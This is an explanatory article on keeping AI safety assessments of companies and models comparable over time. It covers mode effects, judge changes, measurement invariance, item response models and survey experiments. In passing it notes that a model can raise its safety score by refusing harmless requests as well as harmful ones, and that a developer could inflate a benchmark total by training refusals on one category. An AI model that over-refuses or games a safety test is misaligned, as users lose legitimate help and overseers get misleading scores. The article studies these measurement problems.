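# Keeping AI safety assessments comparable over time

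## What has to stay the same for two assessments to be compared

An AI safety assessment scores how carefully an AI company behaves, or how an AI model responds under test. Universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and the companies themselves repeat these assessments, and readers compare the newest score with the last one. That comparison is sound only if the scoring method stayed the same, or if someone has worked out how much the changes to it affected the score.

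For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers score the developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) on what they disclose. In 2023 the team searched the internet for answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. In 2024 it kept the same questions but asked the companies to send in the answers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that the average score had risen from 37 to 58. The two averages alone cannot show whether the companies had become more open, because the first search may have missed things, asking the companies may itself have brought out new material, and some companies had left the list while others had joined it.

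### Companies and models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index as a "measurement instrument" for companies and argues that the field puts most of its measuring effort into the technology instead. An instrument, in this sense, is the whole procedure that produces a score: the questions or indicators, the scoring rules, the scorers and the settings. Two assessments with the same questionnaire are therefore different instruments if their scoring rules, scorers or settings differ.

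Assessments of companies cover practices and disclosures, such as whistleblowing rules, published safety plans and outside testing before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts grades nine companies twice a year. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks.

Model assessments test behaviour, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate.

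Comparisons between assessments of models are easier to check afterwards than comparisons between assessments of companies. A tester can store a model's answers and score them again. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, had 13 models answer each prompt once and scored those answers with five procedures, so any difference between the five results had to come from the scoring. An assessor cannot make a company repeat what it did in 2023. Companies also read the questions, argue about their scores and control much of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, for example, cannot check individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

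The two overlap, though. The same institute uses results from several model benchmarks in its company grades, so a change in a model test can change a company's grade. The transparency index scores each company on one flagship model, and five of the eight companies scored in both 2023 and 2024 had a different flagship in 2024.

Benchmark results already inform decisions to release a model or choose it over another, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that companies cite these results in the documents they publish with new models. Auditors also use them when advising on deployment, and the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST draw on them.

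Reports of a trend can leave out changes in how it was measured. When the transparency index fell to 40 in 2025, the team asked readers of its announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), to keep the "change in criteria" in mind. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of a widely read annual survey of the field, reported the same fall under the heading "AI companies grew less transparent this year" and left out the change in criteria. The United Nations University wrote of transparency "backsliding" after two straight years of improvement, although the index had by then risen only once.

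### The parts of an observed change

It helps to write the difference between two scores as a sum:

*observed change = real change + changed questions + changed mode + changed scorers + changed set of subjects + reactivity + chance*

Real change means a change in the construct, the property that the assessors want the score to reflect, such as transparency or willingness to refuse harmful requests. In the sum, it includes only change that would have happened without the assessment. A score can change when the construct has not, even if the subject's behaviour has changed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that a model can raise its overall safety score by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Its ability to tell a dangerous request from an innocent one may not have changed.

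Assessment teams have to revise their indicators as technology changes, or their questions become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the Human Development Index, a well-known ranking of countries, went through several revisions and kept its standing. But revisions make assessments harder to compare, because they can add or drop questions, or keep a question and require more of the answer. In 2025 the transparency index added new indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set a higher standard for several existing ones.

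The mode is the way information is collected, such as outside search, a company's own report, an interview, or a web form. In external scoring, the assessors find the evidence themselves, while in self-report the assessed party supplies it, regardless of who does the scoring. A mode effect is a difference in scores caused by the mode alone rather than by a change in what is measured. Survey researchers have studied these effects for decades. The Survey Statistician (2023) lists six ways survey modes differ, including how much help respondents get and whether they see or hear the questions. An interviewer can prevent misunderstandings but may also lead respondents to give answers that sound respectable.

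The size of a mode effect is hard to predict. *Modelling Mode Effects for a Panel Survey in Transition* estimated that one survey's redesign could by itself produce significant differences in about 60% of its measures of change. *The impact of mixing survey modes on estimates of change* compared modes on 41 variables in a British panel and found no difference in how much individuals appeared to change. Neither result applies directly to AI companies, which have far more at stake in their answers than most survey respondents. But together they rule out assuming that a change of mode is always harmless or that it always ruins a comparison.

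The judge, meaning the person or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as safe, correct or sufficient, can change the result even when the evidence is identical. One of the benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied, ForbiddenQuestions, comes with a judge that called about 97% of answers to its prompts unsafe. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, called about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first judge counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the second looks for specific harmful detail. Replacing the first with the second between two assessments would make unchanged models look much safer.

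Averages also change when an assessment covers a different set of companies or models, which is called the composition effect. This can be mistaken for a mode effect, because a new way of asking tends to change who answers. *Consequences of mid-stream mode-switching in a panel survey* found small differences in how accurately people recalled facts after some of them switched from interviews to a web survey, and attributed the differences mainly to who had taken part.

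Reactivity is a change in the assessed party that the assessment itself causes. Bommasani and colleagues describe an audit of three companies' face recognition systems, which found large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later, the three companies had narrowed their gaps considerably, while two systems new to the audit had gaps about as large as the original three had at first. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the audit prompted the improvements. A customer who wants to know what a company discloses today can count reactivity as progress, but someone asking where the industry is heading on its own should exclude it.

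Even when everything else stays the same, two results can differ by chance. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of all the prompts a tester might use, and the tester draws 100 of them at random. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Two tests of the same unchanged model on separate draws would differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no margin of error. In company assessments, more of the chance variation comes from borderline scoring decisions. The two researchers who scored each company's answers for the 2024 transparency index initially disagreed on 206 of 1,400.

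### A rise of 20 points

In a hypothetical example, an institute scores ten companies out of 100, and the average is 40. A year later, it publishes an average of 60.

Two companies that had scored 20 each declined to take part the second time. The other eight had averaged 45 in the first round, so the overall average would have risen by 5 points even if no company's score had changed. The eight companies' average then rose to 60. The institute had replaced a few hard questions with easier ones. It had also started asking the companies for evidence instead of searching for it, and they pointed to documents that had been on their websites all along. Its new scorers were slightly stricter than the old ones. Some companies published a policy only because the form asked for one, and a few borderline decisions went in the companies' favor by chance.

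| Part of the change | Points |
|---|---|
| Changed set of companies | +5 |
| Changed questions | +2 |
| Changed mode | +7 |
| Changed scorers | −1 |
| Reactivity | +2 |
| Chance | +1 |
| Real change among the eight | +4 |
| **Observed change** | **+20** |

The headline figure suggests that disclosure has grown by half. Among the companies that stayed, the underlying rise is from 45 to 49.

The author of an invented case knows every entry, but a real institute would have to estimate them, and some take much more work than others. The institute could calculate the composition effect in a minute from the published scores by leaving the two absent companies out of the first average. To estimate the effect of changing scorers, it could have the new team score the old evidence. To estimate the effect of changing the mode, it would have to repeat the outside search in the second year and compare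 the result with what the companies sent. Reactivity is even harder to estimate, because the institute would have to find out why a company published something.

The institute estimates real change by subtracting the other effects from the total, so any errors in those subtractions carry into the estimate. It knows how large chance effects tend to be, but not that chance added one point this time, so its estimate of real change is 5 points. Suppose that its estimates for questions, mode, scorers and reactivity could each be off by 3 points either way, and that chance could add or remove another 3. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(5 × 3²), or nearly 7 points. The institute's estimate would then be 5 points, give or take 7, which is compatible with no real change.

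The sum is only approximate because the parts can interact. In the example, the new questions added 2 points and the new mode added 7. If the new questions had asked mainly about internal practices, which outsiders cannot see, each change alone might still have added the same number of points, but both together might have added 12 instead of 9. The extra 3 points would come from the combination, so the institute would attribute 7 points to the mode if it considered that change first and 10 if it considered it second.

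Something similar happened on a public leaderboard that scores robot-control models by the safety penalties they incur. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, found that a revision of the leaderboard's scoring program had changed both the definition of a fallen object and the rule for when a fall adds to the penalty. Jiang divided the resulting shift between the two changes with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each change's contribution over the possible orders in which they could be made, and assigned about 77% of it to the change in definition. This is a reasonable convention for dividing up an interaction, but the effect of each change still depends on whether the other has been made.

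### Rankings and trends

A ranking compares subjects within one round, while a trend compares results across rounds. They need different things to stay the same, so either can be valid when the other isn't.

If the change of mode in the invented case had added the same 7 points to each of the eight companies' scores, their ranking would be as reliable as before, but the trend would still be wrong by 7 points. Real distortions are seldom so even. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under many combinations of prompts and judges, leaving out the judge that rated nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. The order in the middle varied much more, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine places. Buyers choosing between two middling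 models probably want a ranking most, but one like this gives them little help.

The reverse happens when assessors use the same method for each company every year but different methods for different companies. If company A writes its own report in both years, and outsiders search for evidence on company B in both years, each company's trend may be sound, but A's lead over B may come entirely from how the evidence was gathered. The 2025 transparency index mixed these methods. Its team gathered the evidence for six of the 13 companies, and the rest reported for themselves. The companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign of the effort those companies put in, but the gap could also arise if self-reporting produced fuller evidence or if more open companies were more willing to report.

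When most models score near the top of a scale, their ranking can also become unreliable even though the broad trend remains clear. Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a suite of tests that Stanford researchers run on many developers' models. Older models scored lower. The scores show improvement since 2023, but the order among the leaders may mean very little.

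Jiang's leaderboard lost both kinds of comparison when the developers revised its scoring program in what they labelled a "non-breaking change". The older program often recorded objects as fallen when the robot had never moved, and it added the safety penalty only when the robot completed its task, so the more successful model received a higher penalty. On the same recorded runs, the older program penalized the model π0 more than SmolVLA, and the newer program reversed the order.

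## The theory of measurement invariance over time

Psychologists and survey researchers have a general theory of scoring rules like the one that changed on Jiang's leaderboard. It separates the level of the construct from the rule that converts that level into points, and specifies how stable the rule must be for scores from different dates to be comparable.

### A score as a straight line

For a single question, the usual model is a straight line with an error added:

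*score = intercept + loading × construct + error*

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, write the same model in Greek letters. With a small *t* for the date, it becomes

*yₜ = νₜ + λₜηₜ + εₜ*

Here *y* is the score and η (eta) is the construct, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ (lambda) is the number of points the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected score when the construct is at zero. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, and it averages to zero. Constructs have no natural unit, so analysts choose a zero and a unit by convention.

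Suppose a panel scores a company from 0 to 10 on three questions, and the company's level of safety practice in the first year is 2. The table gives the first-year intercepts and loadings, the scores they produce, and two possible second years.

| Question | Intercept | Loading | First year | Second year, one intercept moved | Second year, company improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
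| Outside testing | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| **Average** | **1** | **2** | **5** | **6** | **6** |

In the first version of the second year, the company has changed nothing, but the panel has started asking for internal documents, which include whistleblowing rules that no outside search could have found. The intercept for the whistleblowing question rises from 2 to 5, and the average score rises from 5 to 6. Anyone who assumes the old line still applies will solve 6 = 1 + 2η and conclude that safety practice has risen from 2 to 2.5.

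In the other version, safety practice really has gone up to 2.5. The average is again 6, but the points are distributed differently across the three questions, so the panel can tell the two cases apart by looking at each question's score. But if the new mode had added 1 point to the first question, 1.5 to the second and 0.5 to the third, the scores would have matched those of a company that had improved, and no analysis of them could have separated the two cases. The panel would have needed other evidence, such as the old documents.

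### Four levels of invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a strict definition of measurement invariance that goes back to a 1993 paper by Meredith. With dates in place of Meredith's groups of people, it is

*F(y | η, t) = F(y | η)*

*F* is the probability of getting a score of *y* or lower, and the vertical bar means "given". Invariance requires two companies at the same level of the construct to have the same chance of every possible score, whatever the year. Scores can still differ, but only because of the construct or chance.

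Few instruments meet the full definition of measurement invariance, and many comparisons don't require all of it. Researchers therefore distinguish four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What has to be equal at every date | Comparison it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which construct | None |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the construct goes together with other things |
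| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct, and so trends |
| Strict | The variance of the errors as well | The same as scalar |

With metric invariance, one unit of the construct corresponds to the same number of points each year. A researcher can then test whether a one-unit advantage in safety practice goes with the same reduction in incidents in 2026 as in 2024. The researcher still can't tell whether safety practice has improved unless scalar invariance also holds, because otherwise the whole scale might have shifted up or down.

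According to Leitgöb and colleagues, most applied studies skip the strict level because it doesn't directly affect comparisons of averages. But it can matter for headlines about the best or worst company. If scorers become less consistent, the scores spread out, and the top score tends to rise even when the average stays the same.

To test these levels, researchers fit a series of models to the answers, each requiring more to be equal over time than the last, and check how much worse the fit becomes. A common measure is the comparative fit index, which is close to 1 when a model fits well. Researchers usually reject a requirement if adding it lowers the index by more than about 0.01.

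In some questionnaires, equal loadings fit the data but equal intercepts do not. *Assessing Callous-Unemotional Traits Across Early Adolescence* reports on a questionnaire that more than 700 young people answered at each of two dates. Requiring equal loadings lowered the index by 0.002, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.051. *User perceptions of individually-tailored health information in digital apps* reports similar falls, of 0.01 and then 0.05, for a scale about health apps. Two questionnaires cannot show how common this is, but they do show that an instrument can pass the metric test comfortably and still be unfit for measuring a trend in averages.

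### Differential item functioning

Many AI assessments use questions with only two outcomes. A company discloses something or it doesn't, and a judge rates an answer safe or unsafe. A straight line suits such questions poorly, because it eventually predicts probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response models replace it with an S-shaped curve. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, give the simplest version, the Rasch model, for correct and incorrect answers. For safe and unsafe ones it would be

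*P(safe answer) = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

*P* is the probability that the model gives a safe answer. θ (theta) is the model's level of the construct, here its tendency to answer safely, and *z* is the difficulty of the question on the same scale. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability, and *e* is the constant 2.718... A model answers safely half the time when its θ equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when θ is one unit above it, and 27% of the time when θ is one unit below.

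A longer version has two more parameters for each question:

*P(safe answer) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − z))*

The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the curve rises, and so how well the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The guessing parameter *c* is the lower limit of the probability, which might be 0.25 for a multiple-choice question with four options. Setting *a* to 1 and *c* to 0 gives the Rasch model again. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept (with the sign reversed, since a harder question lowers the score), and discrimination corresponds to the loading.

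A question shows differential item functioning when subjects from different groups have different chances of passing it even though they have the same level of the construct (θ). If 2026 models pass a question more often than 2024 models, they may be safer, so the analyst has to compare models with the same θ. Suppose the question's difficulty dropped from 1 to 0 between the two years. A model with a θ of 1 would have a 50% chance of passing it in 2024 and a 73% chance in 2026. A more lenient judge could cause such a drop, and so could the appearance of the question in newer models' training data.

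In that example, the change helps models at every level, which makes it *uniform*. The effect of a change in discrimination depends on the model. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and its discrimination doubles from 1 to 2, a model with a θ of 1 passes it 88% of the time instead of 73%, while a model with a θ of −1 passes it 12% of the time instead of 27%. This is *nonuniform* differential item functioning, and an average over many models can hide it completely because the gains and losses cancel.

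Truong and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI models than for people who sit exams, because models differ in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these can change how a question works. They also warn that an item response model provides invariance only if it describes the answers correctly. A safety test that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones may well measure two constructs, and a single θ would then misrepresent both.

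### How many questions have to stay the same

Full invariance is rare in survey data. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed published invariance tests and found that about a third reported partial invariance, in which only some questions keep their loadings and intercepts. Researchers commonly treat two unchanged questions as enough to compare averages.

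The company in the table shows why one question is too few. In the version where the company changed nothing, its second-year score for the safety plan implies a construct level of (5 − 1) / 2 = 2, and its score for outside testing implies 6 / 3 = 2. The whistleblowing score, read with the old intercept, implies 5. An analyst who relied on a single question would get 2 or 5, depending on which one they chose, with no way to check it. With two questions, the analyst can at least compare the results. But the results would also match if both questions had drifted in step, so the rule sets a minimum for doing the calculation and doesn't guarantee that the result is right.

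Researchers disagree about whether two questions are enough in practice. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient and a later, detailed simulation in which it worked under various conditions. The choice of questions matters at least as much as the number. Anchor items keep the same wording across versions of a test, but identical wording doesn't ensure an identical intercept. For example, the question "Does the company publish a safety plan?" helps distinguish careful companies from careless ones while plans are voluntary, but once a law requires plans, careless companies earn the point too.

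Newer methods tolerate some change between dates. One allows many small differences, assuming that they roughly cancel out. Another, called alignment, assumes that most questions have stayed the same and a few have changed. A switch from outside search to self-report could easily break both assumptions, since it may raise many indicators together. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution with the first method when differences are large or systematic, as they could be after such a switch.

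### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Researchers who study organisations often give staff the same questionnaire before and after a training programme. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager divided the changes these questionnaires pick up into three kinds. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes their definitions in full.

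Alpha change is real change, measured with a fixed scale and a fixed concept. For example, a company that used to release its models without outside testing starts giving testers access a month before each release, and a panel applying the same standards as before raises the company's score from 2 to 4.

Beta change is a shift in how a rater uses the scale. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, give the example of someone who rates a behaviour 2 on one occasion and the identical behaviour 3 on the next. Company ratings may well shift downward instead. A panel that gave a short safety plan 4 out of 5 when few companies had one might give the same plan 3 once longer plans have become normal.

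Gamma change is a change in the concept itself. A panel might at first take "safety" to mean that a company's chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and later take it to include control over the AI agents the company runs internally. The company's grade could then fall even though it had behaved the same way and the panel was no stricter about chatbots. Bedeian and colleagues consider a before-and-after comparison nearly meaningless in such a case, unless the programme was meant to change the concept.

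The 2025 transparency index probably combined beta and gamma change. Raising the standard for an existing indicator is a deliberate beta change. Adding new indicators is a gamma change if they alter what counts as transparency; otherwise, it only improves the sample of questions.

Health researchers met the same difficulty when patients rated their own quality of life, and they call it response shift. They distinguish three forms, which Leitgöb and colleagues match to the levels of invariance. Suppose a company's safety staff fill in a yearly self-assessment. After a serious incident, they rate the same monitoring system "adequate" that they had previously rated "strong". This is *recalibration*, and it moves the intercept. If they start to give cybersecurity more weight when they judge the company's overall safety, that is *reprioritization*, and it changes the loadings. If they start to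 count the effects of the company's models on users' mental health as part of safety, that is *reconceptualization*, and it breaks configural invariance.

The two fields' terms overlap only roughly. Recalibration is a form of beta change, and reconceptualization corresponds to gamma change. But Schmitt and colleagues look for beta change in the loadings, and health researchers would see a change in the loadings as reprioritization.

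For a single question, the average change splits into three parts:

*Δμ = Δν + Δλ × α₂ + λ₁ × Δα*

Here Δ (delta) means "change in", μ (mu) is the average score, α (alpha) is the average level of the construct, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first and second dates. The first term on the right is recalibration, the second is reprioritization and the third is real change. Suppose that, across a group of companies, the intercept of the whistleblowing question rises from 2 to 3, its loading from 1 to 1.5, and the average level of safety practice from 2 to 2.4. The average score then rises from 4 to 6.6. Of those 2.6 points, the intercept accounts for 1 and the loading for 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, which leaves 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points of real change. Multiplying the rise in safety practice by the new loading instead of the old one would give 0.6 points of real change, so the split depends partly on convention,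 as it did when Jiang divided the leaderboard's shift between two changes to the program.

The formula needs estimates of the intercepts and loadings at both dates, and respondents don't report when their standards move. One way to detect a shift is to ask them later to rate the past again. Schmitt and colleagues had 110 students rate an instructor in the first week of a course and again around the time of the first exam. The second time, the students also rated how they had felt in the first week. These recalled ratings were more favourable than both their original ratings and their current ones. Taken at face value, the recalled ratings mean that opinion had fallen from a higher starting point than the original ratings showed, but the students may have remembered the first week as better than it was. The team also compared this method with two others, one of which led to broadly similar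 conclusions and the other to rather different ones.

Bedeian and colleagues proposed asking people at both dates to rate an ideal workplace as well as their own. If the ideal ratings all go up by one point, the scale has presumably moved by one point, and the analyst can correct the ratings of the real workplace. Terborg (1982), who was not a neutral judge because he had co-authored a competing method, replied in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change* that the technique could lead to serious problems of interpretation.

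Assessors of AI companies can avoid the problem of memory if they have kept the old evidence. A panel that scored a company 5 last year and 6 this year can rescore last year's file by this year's standards. If the file now earns 4, the panel has become stricter by 1 point, and the company has gained 2 points by the current standard rather than 1. But rescoring cannot correct for a change of mode, because a document that last year's search missed is still missing from the file.

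### Indices that define their construct

All of this treats the construct as the cause of the scores. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, a construct is the common cause of a subject's answers, so that a rise in ability shows up on every question that depends on it. Measures of this kind are *reflective*. Many company indices work the other way round. They add up indicators, and the total defines what the index means by transparency or safety. Sühr and colleagues give the general formula for such a *formative* measure:

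*η = τ + γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + δ*

The construct η is now on the left, as the result of the indicators *y*. Each γ (gamma) is the weight of an indicator, τ (tau) is a constant and δ (delta) is a residual. In an index with one point per indicator, every weight is 1, and the constant and residual are zero.

The difference undermines the tests of invariance. The index is no worse if companies that publish their energy use are no more likely to describe their training data. However, factor models estimate loadings from how answers vary together, so a loading has no clear meaning when the indicators have no common cause. Dropping a few questions from a reflective test only makes the measurement less precise, but dropping them from a formative index changes what the index measures, which is gamma change by definition.

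Companies may have a general inclination to be open that shows in many indicators at once, but correlations among the indicators wouldn't settle whether they do. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that a model with two related abilities and a model with one general ability plus some specific ones can imply exactly the same correlations. It is safer to decide whether to assume a common cause by looking at the claim someone wants to make. Saying that a company disclosed 58 of the 100 items doesn't require a common cause, but saying that it has become a more open organisation does.

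For the more modest claim, the requirement of invariance applies to each indicator separately: the same fact has to earn the same point every year. Two rates describe whether it does. One is the chance that assessors award the point when the company really does disclose the item, and the other is the chance that they award it when the company doesn't. If *s* is the first rate, *f* the second and *d* the share of items that the company really discloses, the expected score as a share of the maximum is

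*f + (s − f) × d*

This is again a straight line, with intercept *f* and loading *s − f*. Suppose an outside search finds 80% of real disclosures and never awards a point wrongly. A company that discloses half of 100 items scores 40. The next year, the company reports for itself, pointing to everything it has disclosed and persuading the assessors to award points for 4% of the items it hasn't. It now scores 52, though it has disclosed nothing new. A company with 80 items disclosed would go from 64 to about 81, and one with only 20 from 16 to about 23. The change of mode raises the average and also widens the gaps between companies, because the most open companies gain the most.

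Assessors can estimate both rates without a factor model by closely checking a sample of indicators each year. They should also compare results indicator by indicator before looking at totals. If the gains are concentrated in internal matters that outsiders cannot see, the mode is a likely explanation. If companies gain just as much on things anyone could have looked up, real change becomes more plausible, although companies can also find their own public documents more thoroughly than a search team.

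### Few companies, dissimilar models

Even for a reflective measure of companies, data would be scarce. The 2024 transparency index covered 14 companies and 100 indicators. A factor model with one construct would need an intercept, a loading and an error variance for each indicator, or 300 parameters in a single year. It would have to estimate the loadings from differences among the 14 companies, which can differ in at most 13 independent ways. By comparison, the questionnaire on callous traits had 11 questions and more than 700 respondents.

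With so few companies, a single unusual one could also be mistaken for a change in the instrument. As Leitgöb and colleagues explain, the intercepts and loadings describe a whole population, and a response shift can be detected only if enough respondents shift in the same direction. Waiting for a larger sample would make little sense, because the dozen or so leading developers are most of the population of interest. Indicator-by-indicator comparison and double-scoring are better suited here because both work with one company at a time.

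Models are far more numerous, but they may not share one measurement model. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One question was about whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. For people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of one model are a doubtful stand-in for a population of people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a question keeps its meaning when the kind of subject changes.

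Some researchers doubt that invariance holds even between language models. They give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal texts could raise a model's average considerably, but nobody would say the model had become more intelligent in general. A safety test made up mostly of questions about weapons would have the same weakness, because a developer could raise the total score by training its model to refuse that one kind of request.

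Truong and colleagues cite evidence against the idea that every model needs its own measurement model. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 language models, one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation across benchmarks. But a general factor shows only that the tests have something in common, not that the loadings and intercepts are equal across families of models, which a fair comparison of averages requires. The benchmarks also measured ability rather than safety. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their framework because the right response to a risky request depends on context and values.

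In practice, testers can run the questions on many models and check whether each question works the same way across developers and release dates. A high model count can be misleading, since many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard are adaptations of a few originals, and testing a hundred variants of one model reveals little about the rest. Testers can also intervene directly, which psychologists seldom can. They could weaken one model's safety training in steps and record how often it passes each question at every step. If a question's pass rate never changes, its loading for that model is close to zero, even if its wording suggests otherwise. Repeating this with models from other developers would show whether the same questions' pass rates change in each of them.

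## Experiments and record checks on self-report

Survey researchers can test whether the mode matters by asking randomly chosen groups the same questions in different ways and comparing the answers. Where records exist, they can also check which answers are true. Researchers can't randomly assign factories to a mode, but they can compare what factories report with what other people measure. They have done this for decades with a public register of toxic pollution in the United States, which resembles company reporting on AI more closely than opinion polls do.

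### How a mode changes answers

In July 2014 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran an experiment with members of a standing panel who normally answered online. It randomly assigned half of them to a telephone interview, and about 1,500 people in each group answered the same 60 questions. According to Pew's report *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), the two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average and by 18 points on the question with the largest difference.

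| Share of respondents who said that | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| they were very satisfied with their family life | 62% | 44% |
| they were very satisfied with their social life | 43% | 29% |
| they talked to neighbours at least a few times a week | 58% | 47% |
| they had lacked money for food in the past year | 20% | 28% |
| Black people face a lot of discrimination (white respondents) | 50% | 37% |
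| Black people face a lot of discrimination (Black respondents) | 71% | 86% |
| they had volunteered in the past year | 61% | 58% |
| they had emailed or texted a friend or relative the day before | 79% | 79% |

Many of the widest gaps are on questions where one answer sounds better than the other. People talking to a stranger on the telephone described happier families and more food at home. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007) argues that this kind of distortion requires three conditions at once. The respondent has to want approval, someone else has to learn the answer, and it has to be clear which answer that person would approve of. A web form mostly removes the second condition, and an automated call with a recorded voice partly removes it. Couper, Singer and Tourangeau point out in *Does Voice Matter?* that people admit to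 more undesirable behaviour in such calls than to a live interviewer. They add that a recorded voice may bring back some of the feeling of being listened to.

White respondents were more likely to acknowledge discrimination against Black people when speaking to an interviewer than online, and Black respondents were less likely to. Pew Research Center suggests that the Black respondents may have softened their answers to keep the conversation comfortable. The two groups were 21 points apart by phone and 49 points apart online. In measurement invariance terms, the survey mode raised the intercept for one group and lowered it for the other, so no single correction would work for both. Across all respondents, the phone figure was 10 points higher than the web figure. Subtracting 10 points from every phone result to match the web would move Black respondents from 71% to 61%, further from their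 web figure of 86%.

A sensitive topic doesn't always produce a mode effect. The two groups gave similar answers about volunteering and their own happiness, although people seem likely to flatter themselves on both. The wording of a question is therefore a poor predictor of whether changing the mode will change its results.

Survey modes also differ in how much effort they encourage. When Pew Research Center asked phone and web respondents how often they had seen a doctor in the past year, the two groups gave nearly identical numbers. But 15% of phone respondents said they had estimated the number from a general impression, against 7% of web respondents. The phone respondents may have been hurrying to avoid keeping the interviewer waiting. They may also have chosen "a general impression" because it was the last of four options the interviewer read out, and people tend to favour the option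 they heard last. On two questions of fact, web respondents took 7 to 8 seconds longer than phone respondents. They may have used the time to think or to look up the answers, but if they were looking them up, they should have done better on both questions, and they did not.

The way a form displays its options can also matter. The web version offered "Never heard of/Not sure" as an answer about politicians, while phone interviewers accepted that answer but did not offer it. 40% of web respondents gave no rating for Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, compared with 31% of phone respondents. The option made no difference for Hillary Clinton, whom almost everyone had heard of. A "not applicable" box on a company questionnaire could have the same effect, attracting answers mainly where the company is unsure what the question covers.

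Survey mode had the least effect on answers about concrete facts. Pew Research Center found little or no mode effect on whether people said they held a passport or a driving licence, or on most of what they said they had done the day before. This is mildly encouraging for assessments that ask whether a document exists. However, the panel members had nothing to gain from claiming to hold a passport, whereas a company being assessed may gain from claiming to have a document.

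### Different answers or different people

When two modes give different results, either the same people are answering differently or different people are answering. Hsu and McFall (2015), in *Mode effects in mixed-mode economic surveys*, separate the two for web surveys, where people without internet access drop out. The difference between a web average and a phone average can be written as

*W − P = (W − P\*) + (P\* − P)*

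*W* is the average answer of the web respondents, and *P* is the average answer of the phone respondents. *P\** is the average answer the web respondents would have given by phone. The first bracket is the measurement effect, because it compares the same people in two modes, and the second is the selection effect, because it compares two groups in one mode.

Nobody can observe *P\** directly, but random assignment provides an estimate of it. If chance alone decides who gets which mode, the phone and web groups are alike on average, so *P* is a good estimate of *P\** and the second bracket is close to zero. Without random assignment, people choose the mode that suits them, and the two brackets can't be told apart.

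Random assignment makes the invited groups similar, but people still choose whether to respond. In the Pew experiment, regular panel members were more likely to take part if they were assigned to the web, and members who had ignored earlier surveys were more likely to take part if someone phoned them. These differences in who responded affected the results of a question about internet use. Among people who went online every day, 36% of the web group said they used the internet constantly, against 28% of the phone group. Earlier answers showed that 40% of the web group were frequent users of social media, compared with 30% of the phone group. When Pew Research Center compared frequent and less frequent social media users separately, the web figure was 5 points higher than the phone figure in both cases. So about 5 of the 8 points look like a measurement effect and about 3 like a selection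 effect. The split is rough, since two people who use social media equally often may still differ in how much they use the internet.

Official records allow a cleaner separation because they also cover people who never respond. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to a live telephone interview, an automated telephone call or a web form. They asked about creditable and embarrassing parts of the graduates' time at university and compared the answers with the university's records. The web form drew the most admissions and the most accurate answers, the live interview drew the fewest and least accurate, and the automated call fell in between.

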